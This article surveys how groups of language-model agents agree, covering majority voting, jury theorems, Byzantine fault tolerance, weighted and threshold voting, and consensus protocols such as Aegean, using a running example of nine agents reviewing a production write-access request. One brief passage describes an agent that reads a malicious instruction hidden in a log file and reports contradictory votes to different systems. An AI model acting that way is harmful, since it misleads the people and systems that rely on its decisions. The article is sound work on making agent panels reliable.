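# How groups of language-model agents can agree on plans and commitments: alternatives to majority voting

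## What it means for a group of AI agents to agree

A multi-agent system gives one task to several agents and combines their outputs into a single result. Each agent is a language model together with its prompt, tools and memory, and the agents may use different models or copies of the same one. When their outputs differ, the system needs a rule for choosing one. The usual rule is majority vote, which takes the option that more than half of the agents choose. Other rules come from engineers of distributed computer systems, who have worked since at least 1980 on how separate machines can reach one decision while some of them malfunction.

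A company might have an automated deployment account that can read its production system, the live system that customers use, but cannot change it. An operator proposes giving the account write access. Nine agents review the request. Each reads it along with a snapshot of the system and the access policy, then approves, rejects or abstains. A wrong approval would let the account alter or delete live data. This example adapts a case from *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) in which every reviewer follows the voting procedure exactly, but the group still approves a change that breaks an isolation boundary inside the system.

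### Votes from one model and from several

The simplest way to collect nine opinions is to ask one model nine times. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method, called self-consistency. The user prompts the model to reason step by step before it answers, and samples with some randomness so that each run can reason differently. A program then discards the reasoning and picks the most frequent final answer. With more than two possible answers, this is a plurality rule, since the winner may have less than half of the votes.

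Wang and colleagues drew 40 samples per question. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, rose from 56.5% with a single answer to 74.4% with the vote. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its own output, adjusted for length, and got 74.1%. The model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions, so the weights added nothing to the plain count. The method is still used. *LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey of techniques for improving trained models, describes it as in effect a majority vote and adds that developers often run a separate verifier on the winning answer.

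Wang and colleagues explain the gain by arguing that, when a problem has one right answer, sound arguments converge on it while faulty ones lead to different wrong answers. This works well for a maths problem, where the wrong answers are practically unlimited, but less well for the write-access decision. A reviewer there can only approve, reject or abstain, so every faulty argument that reaches a verdict reaches the same wrong one. The method also needs a fixed set of answers to count. Approve and reject form such a set, but nine freely written deployment plans do not, unless someone first supplies a test for whether two texts agree.

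Nine samples from one model also share that model's gaps in knowledge. The obvious remedy is a panel of different models, and *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its common form. A coordinator sends the task to each model, collects the answers and reasoning, and often circulates them for another round before counting the answers. In the paper's example, three agents answer 17, 17 and 13 to a problem whose correct answer is 13. After they read each other's reasoning, one agent switches from 17 to 13, which changes the majority from the wrong answer to the correct one.

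### Why voting should work at all

The mathematical case for majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. In the modern statement given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct. Each member independently has the same probability, greater than one half, of being right. The probability that the majority is right then grows with the (odd) size of the group and approaches 1.

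For nine reviewers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right whenever at least five of them are:

P = Σ (k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(9−k) ≈ 0.901

So a group of nine reviewers of moderate quality is right about 90% of the time, compared with 78% for a group of three and 98% for a group of 25.

Both premises matter. If individual answers are no better than chance, voting doesn't make them more accurate. UL2, one of the weaker models that Wang and colleagues tested, scored 50.4% with a single answer and 50.5% with the vote when it had to track whether a coin was heads up after four flips.

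Independence is harder to secure. Nine reviewers who never communicate still read the same request, snapshot and policy, so an out-of-date snapshot misleads all of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such shared influences, which it calls common causes, usually make voters' successes and failures coincide. Errors are correlated when they fall on the same cases more often than independent errors would. In the extreme case, all nine reviewers err on exactly the same requests. The group is then right 70% of the time, the same as a single reviewer, and paying for the other eight adds no accuracy.

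A majority vote can even be less accurate than a single reviewer. Suppose half of all requests are easy and every reviewer judges them correctly. The other half have misleading evidence, and each reviewer judges them correctly only 40% of the time. A single reviewer is then right 70% of the time on average. A majority vote of nine reviewers is right on all of the easy requests but on only about 27% of the misleading ones, or 63% overall.

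### Faults, and what consensus requires

Computer engineers also use majority voting, to build reliable computers out of parts that may fail. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes the standard method, which is to run the same calculation on several processors and take a majority vote on the outputs. This method assumes more than competence. It assumes that healthy processors with the same input all produce the same output, so one whose output differs from the majority is broken. The hard part is making sure that the processors have the same input, because a broken component can send different values to different processors.

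Researchers in the field classify failures by how much damage they can do. In a crash fault, a participant stops responding but never sends anything false, as when a reviewer's model provider goes offline. In a Byzantine fault, a participant may do anything, including lie, collude or tell different things to different peers. For example, a reviewer might read a malicious instruction hidden in a log file, then report "approve" to one part of the system and "reject" to another. The same behavior caused by a software bug is also a Byzantine fault, because the definition doesn't depend on motive.

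A consensus protocol has to meet three requirements despite such faults. Agreement means no two correct participants decide differently. Validity means the decision meets a stated condition on the inputs. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) uses a common version, which requires that if all participants start with the same value, they decide on that value. Termination means every correct participant eventually decides. Any two of these requirements are easy to meet, but all three are hard to meet together. For example, a group that never decides satisfies agreement and validity, and a group that always rejects satisfies agreement and termination.

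A single Byzantine reviewer can prevent agreement under plain majority voting. Suppose four of the nine reviewers approve the write access, four reject it, and the ninth sends "approve" to the access-control service and "reject" to the deployment tool. The service counts five votes to approve and the tool counts five to reject, so they act on opposite decisions.

### Why one liar takes four participants

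The standard fix is to require more than a bare majority. A quorum is the number of matching approvals a protocol requires to reach a decision. A certificate is a set of at least that many signed approvals, which others can check later.

If there are four reviewers (N = 4), at most one of them Byzantine (f = 1), and a quorum is three (q = 3), any two quorums share at least 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 reviewers. At least one of those shared reviewers is correct, and a correct reviewer does not sign both "approve" and "reject" on the same request, so two contradictory certificates cannot both exist. The quorum cannot be larger than three, because the Byzantine reviewer may stay silent and the group would then wait forever for a fourth signature.

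The general rule comes from the same two constraints. Two quorums of size q share at least 2q − N members, and this overlap must exceed f. The protocol must also be able to finish without f of its members, so q can be at most N − f. Substituting this maximum into the first condition gives 2(N − f) − N > f, or N > 3f, so the group needs at least 3f + 1 members. Nine reviewers can therefore withstand two Byzantine members, with a quorum of six or seven.

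Pease, Shostak and Lamport had reached the same number in 1980, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, for a somewhat different setting in which participants exchange unsigned messages that always arrive promptly. Until then, engineers had generally assumed that three processors were enough to tolerate a fault in one of them. To see why three are not enough, suppose reviewers A and B are correct and C is Byzantine. C tells A that it approves and tells B that it rejects. When A and B compare the votes they received, B tells A that C rejected. A cannot tell whether C sent two different votes or B is misreporting, because A holds the same messages in both cases. Further rounds of messages do not help, because C can keep giving A and B conflicting accounts indefinitely.

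With a fourth participant, the group can solve the problem in two rounds. In the first round, each participant sends its own value to the other three, and in the second, each passes on what it heard. Each participant then holds three reports about each peer, one direct and two relayed. It records the value on which at least two of the three agree, or a default if all three differ. If the peer is correct, its direct report matches at least one honest relay, so the participant records the peer's true value. If the peer is Byzantine, it may have sent three different values, but the other three participants are then all correct and relay those values faithfully, so they all hold the same three reports and record the same value. Pease and colleagues extended the procedure to f faults, which takes f + 1 rounds.

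Whether the 3f + 1 bound applies depends on message timing and signatures. A synchronous system has a known upper limit on message delay. Under partial synchrony, which Dwork and colleagues introduced, either a limit exists but is unknown, or a known limit holds only after some unknown time. An asynchronous system has no limit. The smallest group that can survive f faults in each case is as follows.

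| Type of fault | Synchronous | Partially synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | no minimum | 2f + 1 | impossible |
| Byzantine, with signatures | no minimum | 3f + 1 | impossible |
| Byzantine, without signatures | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | impossible |

Signatures remove the bound in a synchronous system because participants know how long to wait for each other's messages, and can then compare the signed votes to prove that a participant has signed two contradictory ones. The correct participants end up with identical lists of votes, but if most of the voters on the list are Byzantine, they can still decide the result of a majority vote. In a later note on the work of Pease and colleagues, Lamport gives 2f + 1 participants as enough with digital signatures, which leaves the correct ones in the majority. Signatures do not lower the bound under partial synchrony, because a group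 that cannot tell a slow member from a silent one has to proceed without the message that would have exposed the contradictory votes.

Language-model reviewers belong in the partially synchronous category. Ruan and colleagues timed three commercial and open models on competition maths problems. In an average round, the slowest took 370.6 seconds and the fastest took 5.8, so a reviewer that has not responded after five minutes may have crashed or may still be reasoning.

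Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision in an asynchronous system if even one participant may crash without warning. Their proof does not rule out protocols that make random choices and terminate with probability 1, or protocols that assume some limit on delay.

Most practical systems take the second of these routes. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, built a protocol for 3f + 1 machines that never produces contradictory decisions, however late messages arrive, and keeps making decisions as long as delays do not grow indefinitely. A file system running on it was only 3% slower than an ordinary one. For the nine reviewers, the protocol's assumptions matter more than its speed. The machines have to be deterministic, meaning that the same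 request in the same state always gives the same result, and language models that sample their output are not. The machines also have to fail independently, so Castro and Liskov recommend that each have a different software implementation, operating system, administrator and password. A designer can use the bound to work out how many faults a group can survive, but has to estimate separately how many to expect. If one cause can disable five reviewers at once, tolerating two faults is not enough. The choice of f therefore depends on how independently the reviewers fail, just as Condorcet's result depended on independent votes.

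### Agreement on a number

Some decisions do not require every agent to choose exactly the same value. Suppose the company grants the write access and five agents have to settle how many minutes it should last. *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1986) relaxes the requirements for this kind of problem. The correct participants' final values must be within a small distance of each other, chosen in advance, and within the range of the values those participants started with.

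A trimming filter makes this possible by discarding the f highest and f lowest values received before combining the rest. Suppose one of the five agents is Byzantine and an honest agent has received 10, 11, 12, 13 and 50. With f = 1, it drops the 10 and the 50 and averages the rest to get 12. The plain average would have been 19.2, well above anything an honest agent proposed. The filter also discards an honest 10, but this does no harm. A value above the honest maximum could survive trimming only if at least f + 1 of the received values were above that maximum, and only f agents are Byzantine. The same argument holds at the low end.

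The Byzantine agent can still send different numbers to different peers. If it sends 0 instead of 50 to a second honest agent, that agent sees 0, 10, 11, 12 and 13, drops the 0 and the 13, and arrives at 11. The honest values started up to 3 minutes apart, and these two agents are now 1 minute apart. Dolev and colleagues proved that with five participants and one fault, the honest spread shrinks at least threefold every round, so four rounds bring it under a tenth of a minute. The method needs 3f + 1 participants in a synchronous system, as before, and more than 5f in an asynchronous one, where exact agreement cannot be guaranteed.

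Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, put this filter in front of language-model agents that have to agree on an integer between 0 and 50. They caution that the 3f + 1 condition guarantees only that a suitable algorithm exists, and that a prompted model that makes up its own way of updating is not necessarily running one. The filter also needs a highest and a lowest value, so it works on things that can be ordered, such as durations, but not on nine written arguments about an access policy.

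### Validity without truth

A group can meet all three requirements and still be wrong. Lamport and colleagues wanted their loyal generals to avoid adopting a "bad plan" as well as to agree, but they found that condition hard to formalise because it means saying what a bad plan is, and they did not attempt it. They observed instead that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither choice could be called bad. That may be fair for a choice between attack and retreat, but it does not apply to the write-access decision, where the change either breaks the isolation boundary or does not, however the reviewers split. Lamport and colleagues also noted that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their solution can guarantee only that every processor uses the same values.

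The usual validity condition can even require a mistake. If all nine reviewers misread the policy in the same way and initially favour approval, the protocol must return approval to meet its specification.

The trouble arises partly because an approval means different things in the two traditions. In Condorcet's setting, a vote is a judgment about the facts. In the protocols of Dwork and colleagues, a participant tries to get the others to switch to a value it has found acceptable, and decides once enough of them report that they have done so. Each report commits its sender to a common course of action but doesn't indicate whether the sender thinks that course is a good one. This is sufficient for processors that only need to stay consistent with each other.

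For language models, He and Yu use "honest" to mean only that a reviewer follows the protocol. They separate this from semantic validity, which is whether the plan meets the task's requirements. A reviewer can authenticate itself, answer on time, send everyone the same vote and still approve an invalid plan. Neither classical fault type describes this false endorsement well. The reviewer has not crashed, and counting it as Byzantine is safe but crude, because it did nothing that its peers could detect as a breach. If enough reviewers make the same mistake, they produce a well-formed certificate for a change that should have been rejected.

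Consensus theory has a partial answer called external validity, which means that the protocol accepts a value only if it passes a fixed test that every correct participant can run with the same result. A program can test whether the access request has a ticket number and an expiry date, but deciding whether the access would cross an isolation boundary requires interpreting a policy written in ordinary prose, which is why the company used language models for this work.

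### Three positions

Proposals for improving on majority vote are of three kinds. The first keeps the vote and tries to count it better, by weighting the reviewers or measuring how much their errors overlap. The second, which includes the work of Ruan and colleagues, adapts agreement protocols from fault-tolerant computing so that a group of models reaches a stable decision that all its members share. The third starts from the gap that He and Yu describe and ties approval to evidence from outside the group, such as tests, records or formal checks. Some disagreements among proponents are empirical, about how often different models make the same mistake and whether models that exchange messages actually come to agree. Others are about what a procedure can deliver even in principle: whether any number of reviewers can certify what a written plan means, whether an approval threshold can guarantee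 anything when errors are probabilistic, and what it takes, once the group has chosen, to ensure that either every party carries out its part or none does.

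## The case for voting with better counting

Voting costs less than discussion and takes less time. Nine reviewers can read the write-access request at the same time, without reading each other's answers. If they give first answers and then discuss the request for three rounds, the company pays for 36 model calls instead of nine, and each round can't start until the slowest reviewer has finished the previous one. A vote also leaves a short record. An auditor can recount nine verdicts by hand, and an engineer who later learns that one reviewer is unreliable can apply a new counting rule to the stored verdicts without rerunning any model.

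Two sets of experiments from 2025 suggest that discussion usually doesn't make groups much more accurate than a vote does. If it did, these savings would matter less.

### How much discussion adds

In what researchers call a multi-agent debate, agents share their answers with one another before voting. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of voting from that of debate. They ran five copies of one model on seven benchmarks, from arithmetic to medical exam questions, and compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two, three or five rounds of debate. The average accuracies were as follows:

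| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five agents, vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Five agents, best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Five agents, five rounds, everyone reads everyone | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Two maths benchmarks account for much of the vote's lead in the Qwen average. On arithmetic, the vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other five benchmarks together, debate scored slightly higher, at 70.3% against 69.1% for the vote. With Llama, the vote stayed ahead on those five as well. The results are therefore stronger evidence that debate adds little to a vote than that it does harm.

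Choi and colleagues explain the pattern with a mathematical model in which each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer. The agent picks an answer at random in proportion to its tallies, then adds one to the tally of each answer it sees, including its own. Suppose five agents all start with a tally of 7 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one. On average, 3.5 of their five answers will be right, so the expected tally after one round is 10.5 out of 15, which is still 70%. One group may produce five right answers and rise to 80%, while another produces only two and falls to 60%, but the average over many debates stays at 70%. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. However, the agents in a group drift together, so their votes are less independent after the debate than before it.

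The argument depends on the assumption that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. If so, switches to a right answer, like the one from 17 to 13 in Ruan and colleagues' example, and switches to a wrong one cancel out on average. The assumption would fail if agents could reliably recognise a sound argument, and Choi and colleagues estimated how much this would help. When they used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning a correct answer, Qwen agents scored 82.9% after five rounds of debate. When they steered agents towards the previous round's majority, which doesn't require the key, the best result was about 76%, just below the plain vote. Debate did beat voting in one test with varied roles, where a team of agents that included a doctor and a psychologist scored 84.2% on medical questions after debating and 82.4% by voting.

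In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) changed only the rule for ending a discussion. Three Llama 3 8B agents, each with its own expert persona, discussed questions from three reasoning benchmarks and three knowledge benchmarks. Under the four voting rules, the agents talked for three rounds and then voted on the proposed answers. Under the three consensus rules, each agent said whether it agreed with the previous message, and the discussion stopped once more than half, more than two thirds or all of them agreed. Voting scored an average of 13.2 percentage points higher than consensus on the reasoning benchmarks, but 2.8 points lower on the knowledge benchmarks.

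Much of the 13.2-point lead came from a set of murder mysteries on which voting scored 54.8% and consensus 28.4%. Kaesberg and colleagues found that the 8B model often failed to follow the prompt on these mysteries under the consensus rules. The larger Llama 3 70B followed it, and the gap disappeared. Averaged over the same benchmarks, voting with the larger model was 4.4 points ahead on reasoning, while consensus was 0.7 points ahead on knowledge.

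Their other findings favour independent work. On a benchmark of multi-step yes-or-no questions, accuracy rose slightly with more agents and fell slightly with more rounds of discussion. It rose by 7.4 points when agents drafted answers alone and then saw only each other's solutions, without discussing them. A voting rule that let agents approve as many answers as they liked did badly because they approved too many, which is a risk for any panel of reviewers. On one benchmark, this left 59% of discussions without a winner.

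### Weighting reviewers by accuracy

A plain count gives a careless reviewer's vote the same weight as a careful one's. If a reviewer is right with probability p, and the reviewers' errors are independent given the true answer, its vote multiplies the odds in favour of its verdict by p/(1−p). Multiplying odds is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so the right weight for each vote is the reviewer's log-odds of being right, ln(p/(1−p)).

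A reviewer that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of ln 9 ≈ 2.20. A reviewer that is right 70% of the time gets ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85, so two of them together have 1.69, and the better reviewer outweighs them. If the better reviewer approves a request that the other two reject, and both verdicts were equally likely to be correct beforehand, approval is right 62% of the time. A reviewer at 50% gets a weight of zero, and one below 50% gets a negative weight, so its approval counts as evidence for rejection.

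A plain majority of these three reviewers is right 86.8% of the time, which is worse than the best of them alone. The weighted vote follows the best reviewer and gets 90%. Adding a third 70% reviewer lets the weaker ones overrule the best when they all agree, which raises the weighted vote to 91%. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that log-odds weighting beats every individual agent unless one agent outweighs all the others combined. It also proves that no other rule is more accurate on average when errors are independent in this sense, and that a plain count is the best rule when all agents are equally accurate. Self-consistency therefore needs no weights, because it samples one model repeatedly.

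With K possible answers, an agent's weight becomes ln((K−1)p/(1−p)) if its errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers. With four answers, this reverses the earlier comparison. Two reviewers at 70% who choose the same answer now outweigh one at 90%, by 3.89 to 3.30, because independent reviewers rarely choose the same wrong answer when there are three of them. This advantage disappears if the reviewers' errors concentrate on one tempting wrong answer.

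Wang and colleagues found that weighting votes by a model's own output probabilities did not improve on a plain count. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) reports that, in one comparison, weighting votes by the agents' stated confidence helped slightly, but only after calibration, which adjusts the stated figures to match how often the agent is right. Calibration needs a set of cases with known answers, which the company may not have for access requests.

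### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate the error rates of several judges when nobody knows the true answers. Their example was a group of doctors assessing the same patients. The procedure first treats the most common verdict on each case as correct and measures each judge against those verdicts. It then uses the error rates to reweight the votes, which gives a new probability for each case, and repeats the two steps until the figures settle. It can estimate separately how often each judge wrongly approves and wrongly rejects.

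The information comes from patterns of agreement. Suppose that reviewers are equally accurate on good and bad requests and that their errors are independent. Two reviewers with accuracies p and r then agree at a rate a that satisfies 2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2r − 1). If the logs show that reviewer A agrees with B 66% of the time and with C 66% of the time, while B and C agree 58% of the time, then

(2p_A − 1)² = (0.32 × 0.32) / 0.16 = 0.64

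and A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation puts B and C at 70%. The equations also allow a solution in which A is right only 10% of the time, so the method has to assume that most reviewers are better than chance.

The method fails badly when reviewers share errors. Suppose B and C are copies of one model and always return the same verdict, still right 70% of the time. Each agrees with A 66% of the time, as before, but they agree with each other 100% of the time. The equations then estimate the accuracy of B and C at 100% and that of A at 66%, so the weighted vote follows the duplicated reviewer.

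Other rules use what each agent's answer predicts about the others' answers. In 2017 Drazen Prelec and colleagues proposed "surprising popularity" for human crowds. People answer a question and also predict how others will answer, and the winner is the option that gets more votes than predicted. This can select a knowledgeable minority's answer when most people share a misconception. Ai and colleagues adapted the idea to language models. They calculate the predictions from records of which agents' answers tend to occur together, instead of asking the models for them.

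Ai and colleagues found that the original rule does worse than a plain vote for a typical group of models. Suppose two reviewers who are always right approve a request, and two who guess at random reject it. A plain vote is tied. In the records, the two reliable reviewers always agree, so an approval from one predicts an approval from the other. The rule therefore predicts 2.33 approvals in total, and because there are only two, it selects rejection. Ai and colleagues inverted the rule, predicting each vote from the answers that the other agents did not give. The predicted number of approvals drops to 1.67, so the inverted rule selects approval. Their proof that the inverted rule improves on a plain vote again assumes independent errors and agents no worse than chance. The improvement it proves is in the average lead of the correct answer, which can grow without producing more correct decisions.

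In experiments with four models from different companies, Ai and colleagues estimated each model's accuracy from patterns of agreement among the models, then applied log-odds weights. Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.7% on judging which of two responses people prefer, from 89.3% to 90.4% on a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 85.2% to 85.8% on predicting which mothers would leave a health programme. The best single model scored 91.0% on the exam, but identifying it required the answer key. On 13,886 exam questions where at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option, the weights raised accuracy from 17.2% to 24.8%.

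### Voting until one answer is far enough ahead

Under first-to-ahead-by-k voting, a group keeps collecting votes until one answer has k more than any other, rather than fixing the number of votes in advance. Clear cases therefore finish quickly, and most of the extra votes go to contested ones.

With two options, the chance of ending on the right one has a simple formula. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, and its probability is p^(w+k) × (1−p)^w. Swapping every vote gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, with probability p^w × (1−p)^(w+k). The first sequence is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever the value of w. The same ratio must hold for all such sequences added together, so

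P(right) = 1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)

For p = 0.9 and k = 3, this is 1/(1 + 1/729), or about 99.9%. The vote takes 3.7 samples on average and is more accurate than a majority vote over a fixed seven samples, which reaches 99.7%.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this rule to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that errs once in a thousand moves would make about a thousand mistakes. The researchers gave every move to a separate set of agents running GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model. Each agent received the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. With k = 3, the system completed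 the puzzle without error.

Voting worked because the steps were small. An agent that has to produce ten moves, each with a 90% chance of being right, gets all ten right only 35% of the time. Long answers also rarely match exactly, so few votes agree. Under the formulas of Meyerson and colleagues, cost grows exponentially with the number of moves given to each agent, but the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the total number of moves. At 90% accuracy per move, a lead of five votes gives about a 98% chance of finishing a thousand moves without error, and a lead of eight does the same for a million. Short tasks also keep irrelevant text out of the prompt, and voting catches a mistake before the next agent builds on it. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) likewise attributes the result to combining task splitting with cross-checks of each piece.

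The method assumes that the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step. If the model favours a wrong move in some position, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to choose that move, even though repeated samples from one prompt are independent. Meyerson and colleagues saw signs of this problem. The first two votes were both wrong on more steps than a uniform error rate would predict, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. They reduced the problem by discarding any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Responses over about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

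The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested whether agents can carry out a plan, not whether they can choose one. This method would suit part of the access review, such as checking whether one role inherits a permission from another. Judging whether the whole change respects the policy's purpose is harder to divide into steps with short answers that can match across agents.

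### Setting the threshold by the cost of mistakes

A bare majority treats a wrong approval and a wrong rejection as equally bad. For the write-access request, a wrong approval could destroy live data, and a wrong rejection costs an operator some time. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, combine the costs with the frequency of bad requests in a single number:

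κ = (share of bad requests × cost of a wrong approval) / (share of good requests × cost of a wrong rejection)

If one request in ten is bad and a wrong approval is 36 times as harmful as a wrong rejection, κ is 4. The group should approve only when the votes alone favour "good" by odds of at least κ, which already accounts for how common bad requests are. For nine independent reviewers who are each right 70% of the time, s approvals give odds of (7/3)^(2s−9). The best threshold is five approvals when κ is 1, six when it is 4 and eight when it is 100.

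Li and Hai tested such thresholds with 28 language models on verifying facts, checking maths solutions, reviewing code and spotting common misconceptions. Each model voted four times on each of 1,557 items with known answers, giving 174,384 votes. They estimated error rates from half of the items, chose thresholds for groups of three to nine voters, and measured the losses on the other half. The loss was the rate of wrong rejections plus κ times the rate of wrong approvals, multiplied by 100. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25. Thresholds that took κ into account but treated errors as independent reduced it to 52.50, and thresholds that also accounted for shared errors reduced it to 50.77.

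More than four fifths of the improvement therefore came from the costs, which a company can estimate without knowing anything about correlation. Shared errors still changed the best threshold in 41% of cases. They can also make a unanimous approval weaker evidence than a divided one, if reviewers' errors overlap more on bad requests than on good ones. A misleading snapshot may lead all nine reviewers to approve a bad request, whereas nine separate judgments of a good request would probably include a dissenter.

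The thresholds are reliable only if error rates and overlaps measured on past cases hold for new ones, and if any wrong votes are mistakes rather than deliberate.

### Overturning a majority

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs that a particular majority is wrong. Three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic debated 1,754 questions from six benchmarks and ended with a two-to-one split on 686 of them. The dissenter was right in 175 of those splits, about one in four. Siding with the dissenter in only those 175 cases would have raised overall accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%, but doing so in every split would have lowered it by 19 points.

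Their rule uses a conventional machine-learning classifier to estimate the probability that the dissenter is right from 22 features of the debate. The most useful features record how much support each side's reasoning received from the other agents. Others record whether the dissenter held its position and how GPT-4o scored each side's arguments. The system overturns the majority only when the estimated probability passes a threshold, which ranges from 0.60 to 0.94 depending on the benchmark. It overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, for a net gain of 1.71 percentage points. When GPT-4o read the same debates and chose the winner itself, it made 70 correct reversals and 94 wrong ones, for a net loss of 1.37 points. He and colleagues attribute this loss to blind spots that the judge shares with the debaters.

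The method assumes that the behaviour that accompanies a wrong majority in labelled examples will also accompany one in new cases. The evidence for this is thin, because He and colleagues chose each benchmark's threshold on the same predictions they used to measure the gain, and one benchmark had only 33 splits. With one threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain falls to 1.08 points. The rule also requires a debate to analyse, so it loses some of the speed and low cost that made voting attractive.

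In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) trained a model to choose among three models' answers to each question, using features such as how similar the answers are. The trained model was 8.1 points more accurate than majority vote and 4.6 points more accurate than the best single model. Training used about 800 labelled questions from each of four benchmarks, and the test questions came from the same benchmarks. A company with only a few dozen reviewed access requests could not expect the same gain.

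### Disagreement among good reviewers

A person who sees a five-to-four vote may conclude that the panel has failed. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often a panel would look divided even if its members were competent, equally accurate and fully independent. They count a panel of K advisers as visibly split when at least two are on each side. With accuracy p and q = 1 − p, the probability of a split is

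P(split) = 1 − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q) − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p)

If nine independent reviewers were each right 70% of the time, at least two would dissent from the majority in 80% of cases, but the majority would be right in 90% of cases. With 20 independent advisers who were each right 90% of the time, at least two would dissent in 61% of cases, and the majority would almost never be wrong.

Adding advisers makes both a correct majority and a visible split more likely, but the correct majority approaches certainty faster only if each adviser's accuracy is above 80%. For large panels of advisers with accuracy p and error rate q, each extra adviser multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by about 2√(pq) and the chance of near-unanimity by about p. These factors are equal when p = 4q, or p = 0.8. Below that accuracy, a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority, starting at 14 advisers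 for 70% accuracy and six for 60%.

A divided panel is more trustworthy when the majority has a larger lead. If 14 independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six. An eight-to-six vote is then exactly as strong as a two-to-nil vote, because only the difference counts, as in ahead-by-k voting. People don't necessarily use this information well. In the experiments of *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a single dissenting AI adviser made people less inclined to conform to the panel but did not necessarily make their decisions more accurate.

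A company can use the same calculation to check whether its reviewers are independent. Nine independent reviewers who are each right 70% of the time should be unanimous on only about 4% of requests. If the logs contain far more unanimous decisions than that, and neither easy requests nor differences in accuracy explain them, Sasahara and colleagues would treat the extra agreement as evidence that the reviewers' errors are linked.

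## The case for fault-tolerant agreement protocols

Unlike a vote on first answers, a discussion needs a stopping rule. Developers usually fix the number of rounds in advance and take a majority vote at the end. Ruan and colleagues object that no single number suits every problem. Their three models converged after an average of 2.0 rounds on grade-school maths and 4.1 rounds on AIME, a set of competition maths problems. A limit of four rounds would therefore waste about half the work on the easy problems and stop too early on some of the hard ones. Each round also lasts until its slowest agent finishes. On the grade-school problems, the fastest model took 1.3 seconds and the slowest 15.2. Dropping one slow model would not have fixed the delay, because DeepSeek-R1 was the slowest in 50% of rounds, GPT-5-mini in 42% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 8%.

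A majority at the end of a fixed-length discussion may have formed only in the last round and might have dissolved in the next. Supporters of agreement protocols therefore want designers to specify what conditions the group's output must meet and which failures the group can tolerate, and then prove that the procedure meets this specification. Prompting alone does not provide that guarantee. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), prompted models often failed to settle on a common number. Anand and Pappas found that such agents missed agreements that are provably possible, although trimming filters helped.

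### What Aegean promises

Ruan and colleagues designed a protocol named Aegean for agents that revise their answers after reading each other's reasoning. They first changed the classical requirements. The usual validity condition would let the group adopt any correct agent's answer, including the weakest agent's. Their replacement assumes that every answer has a quality score that no agent can see, and it requires the output to be at least as good as the best first answer within some majority of the agents. With nine reviewers, that means the best of some group of five. If five of the nine are strong, every group of five includes a strong reviewer, so the output must be at least as good as some strong reviewer's first answer.

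Aegean also relaxes agreement by allowing several answers over time, provided that no later answer is worse than an earlier one. This works for a maths problem, where a user can replace 17 with 13. It works less well for the write-access request, because a better decision may arrive after the account has deleted live data.

### From first answers to a decision

One agent acts as leader and sends the task to the others. Every agent, including the leader, produces a first answer. In a group of nine, the leader waits for answers from only five agents, any of which can form this quorum, and sends those answers to everyone as the "refinement set". Each agent reads the answers and reasoning in the set and returns a revised answer. The first five revised answers become the next refinement set, and the cycle repeats.

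Two settings control when the leader stops. The agreement threshold, α, is the number of agents that must give matching answers. The stability horizon, β, is the number of consecutive rounds the agreement must last. Whatever the settings, the leader may output an answer from one round only after a quorum has replied in the next round. By then, at least five of the nine agents have stored the set that contains the answer.

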